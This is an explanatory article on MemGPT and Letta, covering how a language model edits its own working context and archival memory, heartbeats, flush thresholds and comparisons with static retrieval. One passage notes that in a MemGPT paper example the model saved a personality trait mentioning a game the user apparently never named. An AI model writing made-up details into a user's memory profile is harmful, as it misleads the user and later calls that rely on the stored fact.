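# MemGPT and language-model agents that create and update their own external memory

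## Why would a language model need a memory outside its context window?

MemGPT is a software system that gives a language model a store of text outside its normal input, along with tools for writing, revising and searching that store. *MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system to make a model's limited input appear unlimited. The researchers, then at the University of California, Berkeley, later founded Letta, which sells software for building agents with memory. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until it finishes a task.

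A language model needs a memory outside its context window because it keeps nothing from one call to the next and can read only a limited amount of text in each call.

### Tokens, calls and the context window

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates further tokens one at a time. The context window is the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can read in one call. Instructions, documents and the conversation so far all have to fit inside it.

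Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A fact from Monday's conversation therefore has no effect on Tuesday's unless a program puts it into Tuesday's input. Chat software makes the model seem to remember a conversation by resending all of it with every new message. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this inability to retain information between inputs statelessness, and traces the first memory modules for agents to it.

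Resending everything works until the conversation outgrows the context window, which happened quickly in 2023. Packer and colleagues calculated how many messages would fit in the windows available that September, assuming 1,000 tokens of standing instructions (roughly what MemGPT used) and 50 tokens (about 250 characters) per message. GPT-4's 8,000-token window left room for 7,000 tokens of conversation, or 140 messages counting both sides.

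| Model, September 2023 | Context window (tokens) | Messages that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,000 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 8,000 | 140 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | 16,000 | 300 |
| GPT-4 32k (limited access) | 32,000 | about 600 |
| Claude 2 (limited access) | 100,000 | about 2,000 |

The first version of the MemGPT paper argued that even with a 100,000-token window, someone who talks to a virtual companion or assistant all the time could run out of room in days, or potentially hours. When Packer, Wooders and colleagues revised the paper in February 2024, they added GPT-4 Turbo, with 128,000 tokens, and the open model Yi-34B-200k, with 200,000, but kept the argument. Hours seems a stretch at 50 tokens a message, though an agent that also reads documents fills its window much faster than one that only chats.

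### Why not just use a longer window?

Packer and colleagues gave two reasons, one about cost and one about accuracy.

Long inputs take a lot of computation because nearly all large language models are transformers, whose central operation, self-attention, relates each token in the input to the others. The number of token pairs therefore grows with the square of the input's length. Going from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 makes the input 16 times longer and multiplies the pairs by about 256.

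For evidence on accuracy, the MemGPT paper relies on *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), with which it shares an author, Kevin Lin. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model a question along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and they varied its position. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lower when it came in between. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages.

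A bigger window did not help, since the standard and extended versions of a model produced nearly the same curve on inputs that fit both. But on the simpler task of looking up a random key's value in a list of up to 300 pairs, Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at every length.

These were 2023 models, and the pattern has since changed. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that a fact's position still mattered, but differently than in *Lost in the middle*. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and on long inputs they often had more trouble recovering a fact from the very start than from the middle. Google Cloud's *Long context* guide now claims retrieval accuracy above 99% for Gemini's million-token window. That figure is Google's own and measures only finding information, which is a narrower skill than reasoning over everything in the window.

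In late 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announces one of 4 million, using a sparse form of attention that avoids computation that grows quadratically with input length. By the 2023 table's figures, a million tokens holds about 20,000 messages. Most conversations never get that long, so overflow is a much weaker reason for external memory than it was. But the models are still stateless, so some program has to store the history and choose what to send with each call, even if experiments were to show that it should send everything.

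### Summaries and searches

The simplest way to handle a full window is recursive summarization. When the conversation nears the limit, a model condenses the oldest messages into a short summary, and the software replaces those messages with it. Each time the window fills again, the model condenses the old summary together with the next batch of messages.

Each summary draws on the previous summary instead of the original messages, so a detail dropped in one round can't be recovered in a later one. If each round had a 90% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds. The model also writes the summary before it sees the question, so it can't tell which details will matter. Packer and colleagues called the method inherently lossy and said it eventually leaves large holes in a system's memory.

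*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) shows how even a single summary can lose detail. Isabella, a simulated café worker, is asked what she is passionate about. The model talked about collaborations for events and about cleanliness and organization in a café when it was given a summary of all her experiences. When it was given a few relevant records in full instead, it mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

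Picking out relevant records requires some way of searching by meaning, and the usual one is the embedding. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. Software can then compare two texts *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

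The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity search computes a vector for the query and returns the stored texts whose vectors are most similar to it. A search for "dinner plans" can find a message about booking a restaurant even if the message contains neither word.

Retrieval-augmented generation applies this to language models. A program splits a collection of documents into passages, computes an embedding for each, and stores them. When a question arrives, the program embeds it, fetches the closest passages, and adds them to the model's input with the question before the model answers. Only the fetched passages take up room in the context window, so the collection can be far larger than what the model could read in one call. In the basic version, the model takes no part in the search and never adds to the collection.

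Tool calls can give a model a memory outside its context window. A tool call is structured output that names a function and its arguments, such as a search function and the phrase to search for. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model still only generates text, but if one of the functions writes to a database, that text can change the model's input a week later.

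### Who wrote the memory in earlier systems?

In its later account of agent designs, Letta calls MemGPT "the first example of a stateful agent with persistent memory". Four systems from the months before MemGPT are a test of that claim. They all kept information outside the context window, and they differed mainly in how much of the writing to memory the model controlled.

*Generative Agents*, from April 2023, was a simulated town of 25 characters run by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The program around the model logged every event that a character perceived, with the time, in what Park and colleagues called a memory stream. To choose records for the prompt, it added up three scores, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

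- *recency*, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the record's last retrieval
- *importance*, a rating from 1 to 10 that the model supplied when the record entered the log
- *relevance*, the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation

The model also wrote some entries itself. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program prompted the model to write questions about the latest 100 records and then draw conclusions from the records a search returned. Those conclusions, called reflections, went into the same stream, as did the characters' plans. The program set the schedule for this writing, and nothing ever replaced an old record. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes the stream as an append-only log.

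The memory persisted. One character, Sam, met another, Latoya, in the park and heard about her photography project. When they met again later, he asked her how the project was going.

*MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion chatbot that stored dated conversation logs, daily summaries, an overall summary, and a portrait of the user's personality. A model wrote the summaries and portraits in response to fixed prompts, but it did not control which memories faded. That was determined by a formula borrowed from the psychology of forgetting, *R* = e^(−*t*/*S*), where *R* is the share of a memory retained, *t* is the time since its last recall, and *S* is its strength. Strength starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and resets *t* to zero, so after one unit of time, retention is 37% for a new memory and 61% for one that has been recalled once.

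*RET-LLM*, from May 2023, moved the decision to write to memory into the model's output. Modarressi, Imani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Alpaca, a small open model, to generate write and read calls as part of its text. A write call stores a fact as a triplet, such as (Mark Zuckerberg, CEO, Meta Inc.), and a read call looks up triplets by one or two of their parts. Modarressi and colleagues criticised *Generative Agents*, saying that its language model had no control over what entered or left the memory. Their evidence is thin, since they present the work as a concept paper and support it with selected examples where the plain model failed and theirs succeeded. Their interface also had no call for deleting or replacing a triplet, although they describe the memory as updatable.

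*ChatDB* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, June 2023) did have such operations. It connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to an ordinary MySQL database, and the model wrote the commands that inserted, updated, deleted and selected rows. The model could also revise a planned command after seeing the result of the previous one. The test used 70 invented records of a fruit shop's purchases, sales, price changes and returns, with 50 questions about them. ChatDB clearly beat the same model without a database. However, all 70 records came to about 3,300 tokens, which fitted inside the plain model's window of 4,096. The experiment is therefore evidence that a database helps with exact bookkeeping over several steps, but it did not test conversations too long for the window.

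Read literally, Letta's statement is wrong. *Generative Agents* had agents with persistent memory six months earlier, and in ChatDB a model was already changing and deleting stored records with its own commands. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that MemGPT was new relative to these four systems, though not necessarily first. In MemGPT, the model can edit a standing block of text inside its own context window and receives a warning when old messages are about to leave it. None of the four has either feature. The revised MemGPT paper discusses *Generative Agents* among its related work but not the other three. In 2026, Luo and colleagues placed *Generative Agents*, MemoryBank, ChatDB and MemGPT together in the earliest of their three stages of agent memory, which they call storage.

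### The operating-system analogy

Packer and colleagues based MemGPT's design on virtual memory, which operating systems have used since the 1960s to work around limited fast memory. A computer has a small amount of fast memory, called RAM, and a much larger and slower disk, but its processor can work only on data in RAM. Virtual memory lets each program run as though it had a large memory to itself. The operating system divides that memory into blocks called pages, keeps only some of them in RAM, and moves pages out to disk when RAM fills up. If the program then needs one of those pages, the hardware raises a signal called a page fault, and the operating system pauses the program, copies the page back into RAM and lets the program continue. Moving pages back and forth this way is called paging.

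MemGPT uses the context window like RAM and databases outside it like a disk. Old messages leave the window when it fills, and a search brings them back. Packer and colleagues compare this retrieval to a page fault.

The comparison with virtual memory is loose in one important way, because MemGPT relies on the model to do much of the paging. An ordinary program takes no part in paging and cannot miss a page it needs, since the hardware detects every attempt to use an absent one. The model in MemGPT has to generate a search call with terms good enough to find the right text, and no hardware raises a fault if it answers without searching.

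## How does MemGPT let a model edit its own memory?

MemGPT lets a model edit its memory through tool calls, which the surrounding program carries out by changing a stored string or querying a database. The program also automatically logs every message, removes old ones from the context window and issues warnings. The model has more control over some memory stores than others.

### Who can write to each store?

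Packer and colleagues divide MemGPT's text into main context, which is everything currently in the context window, and external context, which is everything outside it. Main context contains the system instructions, the working context and a message queue, in that order. External context has two databases, recall storage and archival storage. The queue manager handles messages, and the function executor runs the model's tool calls.

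| Store | Location | Who writes to it | When the model can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Context window | The developer, in advance | In every call |
| Working context | Context window | The model, by tool call, after the developer supplies a starting text | In every call |
| Message queue | Context window | The queue manager | In every call, until the queue manager removes the message |
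| Recall storage | Database | The queue manager | After a search |
| Archival storage | Database | The model, by tool call; users and developers can also load documents | After a search |

The system instructions stay the same for as long as the agent exists. They describe each memory store and its purpose, and they list the names and arguments of the functions the model can call, with a plain-language description of each. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 to generate function calls, but MemGPT's stores were new to the model, so it could learn about them only from these instructions.

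PromptHub's *System instructions example for Letta (formerly MemGPT)* reproduces a version of these instructions. They explain that the model runs in short bursts, that it always sees core memory (Letta's name for working context), and that it has to search for anything in the two databases. They also call memory editing "a key part of what makes you a sentient person", presumably to keep the model in character. They give very little guidance on what to save. Core memory is for key details about the user and the agent's persona, and archival memory is for reflections, insights and other data that won't fit in core memory but are too important to leave only in the message log. The model has to decide which facts count as key or important.

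Working context is a fixed-size block of unstructured text. In Letta's software, it has two sections by default, one about the user and one about the agent's persona, each limited to 2,000 characters. At the MemGPT paper's rate of about five characters per token, each section holds roughly 400 tokens. The agent can rewrite its own persona as well as its notes on the user.

The message queue holds a rolling history of recent user messages, agent replies, system messages, and the inputs and outputs of tool calls. Its first entry summarizes messages that are no longer in the queue. A model writes this summary, but the queue manager controls when it is requested and which messages it covers.

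Recall storage is the complete message log. The queue manager copies each incoming message and model output into it, so Letta provides no tool for inserting anything there. When the model searches the log, the queue manager adds the retrieved messages to the back of the queue, where the model can read them in its next call.

Archival storage holds pieces of text of any length. The first version of the paper describes it as overflow for working context, for facts and preferences that exceed the block's limit. It can also hold documents that someone has uploaded, in which case the model may search thousands of passages it didn't write.

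Only working context and archival storage contain text that the model chose to write. Everything else in MemGPT's memory comes from a developer or from the queue manager, which processes every message the same way.

### The six original tools

Letta's *MemGPT agents (legacy)* lists six basic tools. The paper's figures use other names for some of them, such as `working_context.append` for `core_memory_append`, but the operations are the same.

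| Tool | Arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `send_message` | The message | Shows a message to the user |
| `core_memory_append` | Section, new text | Adds a line to the end of a section of working context |
| `core_memory_replace` | Section, old text, new text | Replaces the old text in that section with the new |
| `conversation_search` | Query, page number | Returns matching messages from recall storage |
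| `archival_memory_insert` | Text | Adds an entry to archival storage |
| `archival_memory_search` | Query, page number | Returns the entries closest in meaning to the query |

MemGPT agents have no ordinary chat mode, so they reply to the user by calling a tool, `send_message`. Letta points out that developers can add tools for other channels in the same way. Any text the model generates outside `send_message` is a private inner monologue, which the prompt reproduced by PromptHub limits to 50 words. The user therefore doesn't see the model's edits to its memory unless the software displays them or the model mentions them in a message.

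Letta's documentation shows the code for the two core memory tools, each of which is essentially one line. The first adds a line break and the new text to the end of a section. The second replaces old text with new text, and the model must reproduce the old text exactly. To delete text, the model replaces it with an empty string.

The replacement line uses Python's standard string replacement function, which returns the text unchanged if it finds no match. As printed, the tool would change nothing and return no error if the model slightly misquoted the phrase it wanted to replace. If the phrase occurred twice, the tool would change both occurrences. The model could notice either problem because every call includes working context, but the code doesn't report it. A later replacement tool returns an error when the old text occurs more than once.

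Archival storage has no counterpart to `core_memory_replace`. The model can insert entries and search for them, but none of the six tools revises or deletes them. Letta's *Archival Memory* calls these entries "agent-immutable", meaning agents cannot easily change them, although developers can through their own code. If an agent has stored the user's employer there and the user changes jobs, the agent can add an entry with the new employer, but the old entry stays, and a later search may return either or both.

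Letta advises keeping anything that changes often in working context, where the model can overwrite it. That is sensible, but by default the model can revise only about 4,000 characters there, while archival storage has no practical limit. Letta gives the example of an agent with more than 30,000 archival entries. So nearly all of what a long-lived agent has chosen to save may be in archival storage, where the agent can't correct it.

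Some versions of the software had more than six tools. Letta's command-line program at one point listed eight. The two additions were `conversation_search_date`, which searches the log by date, and `pause_heartbeats`, which suspends the signals that make the agent run again. Neither changes stored text.

### What happens between an event and a reply?

A model runs only when a program calls it, so MemGPT needs rules for when to run the model and when to stop. It runs the model in response to events. The most common event is a user's message, but Packer and colleagues also count system messages such as memory-pressure warnings, user actions such as logging in or finishing an upload, and timers, which let an agent act when nobody has written to it.

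Each event starts the same cycle:

1. A parser turns the event into plain text. The queue manager adds this text to the message queue and to recall storage.
2. The queue manager joins the system instructions, working context and message queue into one string and runs the model on it.
3. The function executor parses the output. If the output is a tool call with valid arguments, the executor runs the function.
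4. The program adds the result to the message queue, including any error.
5. If the tool call included a request for another run, the program returns to step 2. Otherwise it waits for the next event.

MemGPT returns errors to the model as text. In the paper's example, the model gets an error when it tries to add to main context that is already full. It can read the error on its next run and respond, perhaps by shortening an existing line to make room. From the model's point of view, only this error enforces the size limit. Nothing else removes text from working context, so a full block stays full until the model edits it.

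MemGPT splits search results into pages because returning them all at once could overfill the context window. In one of the paper's figures, the agent searches archival storage for "nobel physics" and gets the first 10 of 124 results, labeled page 1 of 13. To see the next 10, it repeats the search and asks for page 2. Reading every result would take 13 tool calls. The model can stop at any page, so it may miss an answer on a later one.

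The request for another run in step 5 is called a heartbeat. Every tool has an extra argument, `request_heartbeat`, which defaults to false according to Letta's *Heartbeats (legacy)*. When the model sets it to true, the server finishes the tool call, adds a system message acknowledging the request, and runs the model again. This lets an agent search, read the results and then reply, all after a single message from the user.

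The agent stops by default, which makes it easy for a weak model to go wrong. If the model searches its log but leaves out the flag, the results arrive in the queue, but the model doesn't read them and the user gets no answer until another event, such as a second message, triggers a new run. With the opposite default, the agent would keep running until it generated an explicit stop signal, and each extra run requires another model call. In Letta's software, a failed tool call triggers a heartbeat automatically, so the agent gets a chance to correct its mistake even if it didn't set the flag.

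MemGPT depends on the model producing valid function calls. In October 2023, Packer and colleagues reported that GPT-4 rarely made mistakes with MemGPT's functions. GPT-3.5 consistently generated incorrect calls, and popular variants of Llama 2 70B, including some fine-tuned for function calling, sometimes generated calls to functions that weren't in the schema. They concluded that only the specialized GPT-4 models performed reasonably well, and called the reliance on them a significant limitation. They also expected open models to catch up, and open models now routinely generate valid tool calls, though choosing which calls to make is a harder problem.

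### When does the context window fill up?

The queue manager tracks how many tokens main context is using and acts at two thresholds, for which Packer and colleagues give the examples of 70% and 100% of the context window. When usage passes the first, called the warning token count, the queue manager adds a memory-pressure warning to the queue so that the model can save what matters to working context or archival storage. At the second, called the flush token count, it removes a batch of old messages, for example half a window's worth, and has a model update the recursive summary at the front of the queue.

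Take GPT-4 with its window of 8,192 tokens, and use the paper's estimates of 1,000 tokens for the instructions and 50 for each message. After *n* messages, main context holds

1,000 + 50*n* tokens.

The warning threshold is 0.7 × 8,192, or about 5,734 tokens. The conversation passes that threshold at message 95 and the full 8,192-token window at message 144. (The paper's table gives 140 because it rounds the window to 8,000 tokens.) Half the window is 4,096 tokens, so the queue manager removes about 82 messages and leaves about 62, with the new summary in front of them.

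| Stage | Tokens in main context | Messages so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0 |
| First warning | 5,734 | 95 |
| First flush | 8,192 | 144 |
| Just after the flush | about 4,100, plus the summary | 144 |
| Second warning | 5,734 | about 177 |
| Second flush | 8,192 | about 226 |

About 49 messages pass between each warning and the next flush, which seems like plenty of time for the model to save a few facts. After the first flush, a new one comes roughly every 82 messages. By message 1,000 there have been 11 flushes, so anything the current summary retains from the start of the conversation has been summarized 11 times.

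This count leaves out working context, tool calls and tool results. If both of Letta's default sections of working context were full, they would take up about 800 tokens, and the first warning and flush would each come 16 messages sooner. Tool calls and their results also go into the queue. A page of ten 50-token messages from the log uses 500 tokens, a fifth of the space between the warning and the flush. The summary also takes up space. An agent that searches often will therefore flush its queue considerably sooner than the table shows.

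The thresholds are only examples, and the paper reports no experiment comparing different values. An earlier warning would give the model more time to save things but would interrupt it sooner. Removing more messages at once would make flushes less frequent but leave less of the recent conversation in the context window.

If the model does not act on the warning, the flush still happens. No messages are lost, because recall storage already has a copy of each, but the flushed messages are no longer in main context. Unless the summary or working context mentions a fact from them, nothing in main context indicates that the model could search for it.

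### A conversation from the paper

The MemGPT paper illustrates the system with short exchanges between an agent and a user whose boyfriend is named James. These examples show what the tools are for, but not how reliably a model uses them.

On February 7 the agent asks about the user's day, and the user says that James baked a birthday cake. A memory-pressure alert appears, and the model appends two entries to working context, "Birthday is February 7" and "Boyfriend named James". The figure shortens the alert to a few words, but a similar example in the paper's first version prints it in full. The full alert warns that "the conversation history will soon reach its maximum length and be trimmed" and advises the model to save anything important first.

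The model had to infer that the birthday was February 7 from the date of the conversation and the mention of a cake, because the user never stated it. The inference was probably right, but if James had baked the cake a day late, the agent would have recorded the wrong birthday, and the error would have been included in working context in every call from then on.

The example in the first version involves more interpretation. When asked about an interest in Formula 1 and sailing, the user answers "speed of course, the thrill and the adrenaline". After the warning arrives, the model records a "Key Personality Trait" of enjoying high-speed activities such as Formula 1 and intense gaming sessions in *CSGO*, a shooting game. The excerpt doesn't mention the game anywhere else, so the model either took it from earlier text or made it up, and the entry doesn't show which.

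The model can also write to memory without a warning. In another example from the first version, a user called Chad mentions a birthday cake on October 11, and the model immediately saves the date and the kind of cake. Saving a fact when it comes up is safer than waiting for a warning, since by then the queue may hold a hundred messages for the model to look through.

The exchange with James's partner continues on the same date. The agent asks what else they did to celebrate, and the user says "yeah we went to six flags!", referring to the chain of amusement parks. The model could simply have said that this sounded fun. Instead it searches recall storage for "six flags" and gets three messages:

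- from January 24, 2024, "lol yeah six flags"
- from January 14, 2024, "i love six flags been like 100 times"
- from October 12, 2023, "james and I actually first met at six flags"

The agent then asks whether the user went with James and adds that it's cute that they met there. This takes at least two runs of the model, one to generate the search with a heartbeat request and one to generate the reply.

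In this conversation, working context contained James's name because the model had chosen to save it. As far as the figures show, the model had not saved the place where the couple met, and it could recover that detail four months later only because the program logs every message. The automatic log makes up for some of the model's failures to save, but only if the model searches it, and here the user asked no question that called for a search.

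A week later, the user says the relationship has ended, and the model replaces "Boyfriend named James" with "Ex-boyfriend named James" in working context.

### Where the operating-system analogy breaks

Packer and colleagues call this virtual context management, after virtual memory. AI Engineer (2025), in notes on Packer's workshop, limits the comparison to memory management because a model doesn't replace every part of an operating system. Even in memory management, the model and the operating system differ greatly.

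A real operating system moves data between memory and disk in a way that is invisible to the running program. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, lists this invisibility as a major goal of virtual memory (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2020). MemGPT's instructions, by contrast, describe the storage arrangement to the model at length, because the model has to choose what to save and what to fetch. Letta describes the "OS" that manages the memory as a language model. The same model is also the program whose memory is being managed.

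MemGPT is more like overlays, a technique that predates virtual memory. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, explains that before the Atlas computer introduced demand paging in the early 1960s, programmers wrote explicit instructions to swap sections of a program in and out of limited memory. Virtual memory made this swapping automatic. MemGPT makes it explicit again, but the model chooses what to swap while it runs, whereas a programmer could plan and test those choices in advance.

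MemGPT does not let the model choose which messages to remove from its context. The mechanism described in the paper removes the oldest messages, whether or not they are relevant, although the paper also says that MemGPT enables the model to evict less relevant data. Mason notes that the model can save information but cannot explicitly release it. This is true of messages in the queue, but the model can delete text from working context by replacing it with nothing. If the user pastes in a long article and asks one question about it, the article stays in the queue until it is among the oldest messages at a flush, even if it is no longer needed. Mason's system adds a tool that lets the model release such text early.

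Retrieval also differs from that of an ordinary program, which asks for a page by its address and gets back exactly what it stored. The model in MemGPT supplies a query, and the messages that match it best are added to the end of the queue without the messages that originally surrounded them. In the Six Flags example, the agent receives "lol yeah six flags" but not the message the user was answering.

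Operating systems try to fetch pages from disk as rarely as possible, because fetching is slow and keeping a page in RAM takes no extra work. With a language model, every token in the context window adds to the processing for every call. In Mason's example, a 5,000-token file that stays in the window for 20 turns adds 100,000 tokens of processing, while removing it and reading it again once, when needed, adds 5,000. By this reasoning, a system should remove text readily and accept that it will have to fetch some of it again.

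Mason's sum counts only the retrieved text, but a search in MemGPT also takes an extra run of the model, which processes everything else in the window again. With the earlier 8,192-token window, that adds about 4,100 to 8,200 tokens per search. A flush removes about 4,100 tokens, so each search cancels the reduction from one or two calls. The flush still saves tokens overall if the model searches only occasionally, but not if it searches before every reply. Prompt caching also changes the sum, because model providers can avoid reprocessing the beginning of an input when it hasn't changed. In the coding sessions Mason measured, 93.5% of input tokens came from such a cache. Working context comes before the message queue, so when the model edits it, the provider has to reprocess the messages that follow.

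When a program regularly uses more pages than fit in RAM, the operating system spends its time moving them back and forth. This is called thrashing, and it can happen to language-model agents too. Mason observed it in a 681-turn session with a coding agent, in which the software removed text 680 times and the model requested removed text 659 times. The same three files were repeatedly removed and restored, and the session ended when it reached the provider's limit on requests. This was an extreme case, and a more ordinary session had 15 removals and one such request. Mason's software removes text by different rules from MemGPT's, but MemGPT could get into a similar loop. Search results take up space in the message queue, so the next flush comes sooner. If a task needs more text than the window can hold, the flush will remove results that the model then has to search for again.

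## How does this differ from static retrieval?

In static retrieval, a program searches a fixed store and a model answers from the results. A MemGPT agent chooses when to search and what to search for, and it can also use tool calls to change the memory it reads later.

### The two processes as formulas

For a question *x* and a store of passages *D*, basic retrieval-augmented generation comes down to one formula, in which LM is the language model and top-*k* picks the *k* passages that best match the question:

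*y* = LM(*x*, top-*k*(*x*, *D*))

The answer *y* depends only on the question and those *k* passages. The method's original paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), used a probabilistic version. In one form of it, the model works out how likely an answer is given each passage *z* separately, and the system adds up the results, weighting each by the retriever's probability for that passage:

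*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the top *k* passages

Most systems now just put the question and the retrieved passages together in one prompt (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*).

An agent that can write needs a second equation, for what happens to the store. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives this pair:

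*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *R*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*ₜ, such as a user's message or a tool result. The function *R* reads from the memory *M*ₜ, and the model π chooses an action *a*ₜ given its goals *g*ₜ. The function *U* then produces the next memory state from *M*ₜ, the input, the action, any feedback *o*ₜ from the environment and any reward *r*ₜ.

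Static retrieval is the special case in which *R* is always a top-*k* search for *x*ₜ, the action is always an answer, and *U* does nothing, so *M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ. In MemGPT, the action may be a search, an edit, a new archival entry or a message to the user.

Du's equations don't quite fit MemGPT, because they put reading before the action and MemGPT's searches are themselves actions. In MemGPT, *R* best matches the text that the program includes in every call, mainly working context and the message queue. Search results arrive as part of the next input, *x*ₜ₊₁. *U* is also split between the queue manager, which logs messages automatically, and the model, which makes the other changes.

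### Four differences

Static retrieval usually searches with the user's own message, which Du considers a poor query in many cases. For example, someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share no words with the question. A MemGPT agent can use the recent conversation to write a better query. This made little difference in the MemGPT paper's Six Flags example, because the user's message already contained "six flags" and a search with the whole message would probably have found the same lines.

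Static systems can rewrite questions too. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compares two systems that share a search engine and an answering model. The static one turns each question into several queries and gives the model the best 15 passages, but it has to write all its queries before it gets any results.

A system that searches only once can't recover from a bad query, as Tang and colleagues point out, and its model can't ask for more evidence. In the Taiwanese comparison, the agent gets only five passages per search, so it needs three searches to read as many as the static system gets at once, but it can search again after reading each set. MemGPT's heartbeats also let an agent search repeatedly.

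Under static retrieval, conversations don't change the document collection, though a company may update it every night. In MemGPT, what an agent writes to memory on Monday can improve or worsen its answer on Tuesday. Du warns that a single bad write can affect many later steps.

In static retrieval, the model sees only the stored passages that a search returns. A MemGPT agent also sees its working context at all times, without a search. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an always-visible memory can matter. Each of its 125 tasks pairs a personal fact with a later question that depends on it but doesn't resemble it. For example, a user who owns a cat asks whether lilies would make a good centerpiece, and many lilies are toxic to cats.

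They inserted each fact into a log of 47 conversations and compared several ways of getting it to GPT-5-mini, the model that answered:

| How the fact could reach the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Placed directly in the prompt | 84.0% |
| A text file of at most 200 lines, included in every prompt | 68.8% |
| Best system that searched after the question arrived | 16.0% |
| An agent allowed up to 15 search steps | 4.8% or 7.2%, depending on the embedding model |

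Most of the systems that searched could recall the fact when asked for it directly. Repeated searching didn't help because the agent would have had to think of cats before it could search for them.

The size of this gap depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates because the question was too similar to the fact needed to answer it, so the remaining tasks are all cases where similarity search is likely to fail. The benchmark doesn't measure how often such cases come up in ordinary use. GPT-5-mini graded the answers.

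MemGPT was not among the systems tested, and the text file is only roughly comparable to working context because a separate model call rewrote it after each conversation and it could be larger. At 200 lines of 50 characters, the file would hold 10,000 characters, compared with about 4,000 in the two default sections of working context. A visible block also isn't enough by itself, since MemoryOS, which was tested, includes a user profile in every prompt but scored at most 14.4%, and the needed fact rarely reached the model.

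### When a fact changes

The MemGPT paper's breakup example shows what editing memory can add. Suppose a static system searches a log of the five messages below, all from the paper's figures. In January 2025 the user asks, "who should i invite to my birthday dinner?" The question and the similarity scores are invented.

| Date | Message | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| October 12, 2023 | james and I actually first met at six flags | 0.38 |
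| January 14, 2024 | i love six flags been like 100 times | 0.22 |
| February 7, 2024 | fun my bf james baked me a birthday cake | 0.71 |
| February 7, 2024 | yeah we went to six flags! | 0.31 |
| February 14, 2024 | actually james and i broke up | 0.27 |

With *k* = 3, the search returns the messages about the cake, the first meeting and the trip to Six Flags. The message about the breakup ranks fourth, so the model doesn't see it and may well suggest inviting the user's boyfriend, James. Cosine similarity doesn't account for dates or contradictions between messages. In a similar example from Du, an assistant sends a birthday card to a user's ex-partner at an old address.

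A recency score like the one in Generative Agents would not help here, because at a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, the messages about the cake and the breakup would both score almost zero after eleven months.

In MemGPT, the model changed "Boyfriend named James" to "Ex-boyfriend named James" on February 14. When the question about the dinner arrives, the corrected line is already in the context window, along with the date of the user's birthday. If the agent also searches its log and finds the message about the cake, the corrected line shows that "my bf james" is out of date.

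This works only if the model makes the edit. If it had missed the breakup, "Boyfriend named James" would have stayed in working context, and every later call would have included the outdated fact. A static search would at least return the breakup message for some questions.

There is a good case for leaving the log unedited and letting the model that reads it sort out the dates. With *k* = 4, the search above would have returned the breakup, and a capable model could see that it came after the cake. In a log of thousands of messages, nobody knows in advance how large *k* has to be, but an agent that can search repeatedly could read "my bf james" and then search for "james". A text search for that name returns three dated messages, and the latest is enough to resolve the question without editing the log.

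Overwriting also removes history from working context. "Ex-boyfriend named James" preserves the relationship but not when it ended. If the model had written "Single" instead, working context would no longer mention James. A system whose only memory is an editable profile could not then answer a question about whom the user was dating the previous January. MemGPT could still answer it by searching recall storage.

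When the model edits its memory, it works out the current state only once, when the new information arrives. With a log, it has to find the right messages and work out the current state again for every question that depends on the fact. But a mistaken edit is harder to notice, because the old text is no longer there to compare it with. Some later systems keep both versions. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Zep, which stores facts with the periods during which they were valid.

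### Retrieval methods in between

Several earlier systems gave a model some control over searching, and the revised MemGPT paper cites three of them as related work.

WebGPT, which OpenAI researchers introduced in December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions with a text-based web browser. The model could send a query to Bing, follow links, scroll through pages and quote passages (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). Each command started from a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was a summary that the program supplied. The program also saved the quoted passages and gave them to the model when it wrote the answer. Choosing passages to quote is a simple form of writing to memory, but the program used the quotes for only one answer. Packer and colleagues compare MemGPT's paging of search results to how WebGPT limits the amount of text the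 model reads at once.

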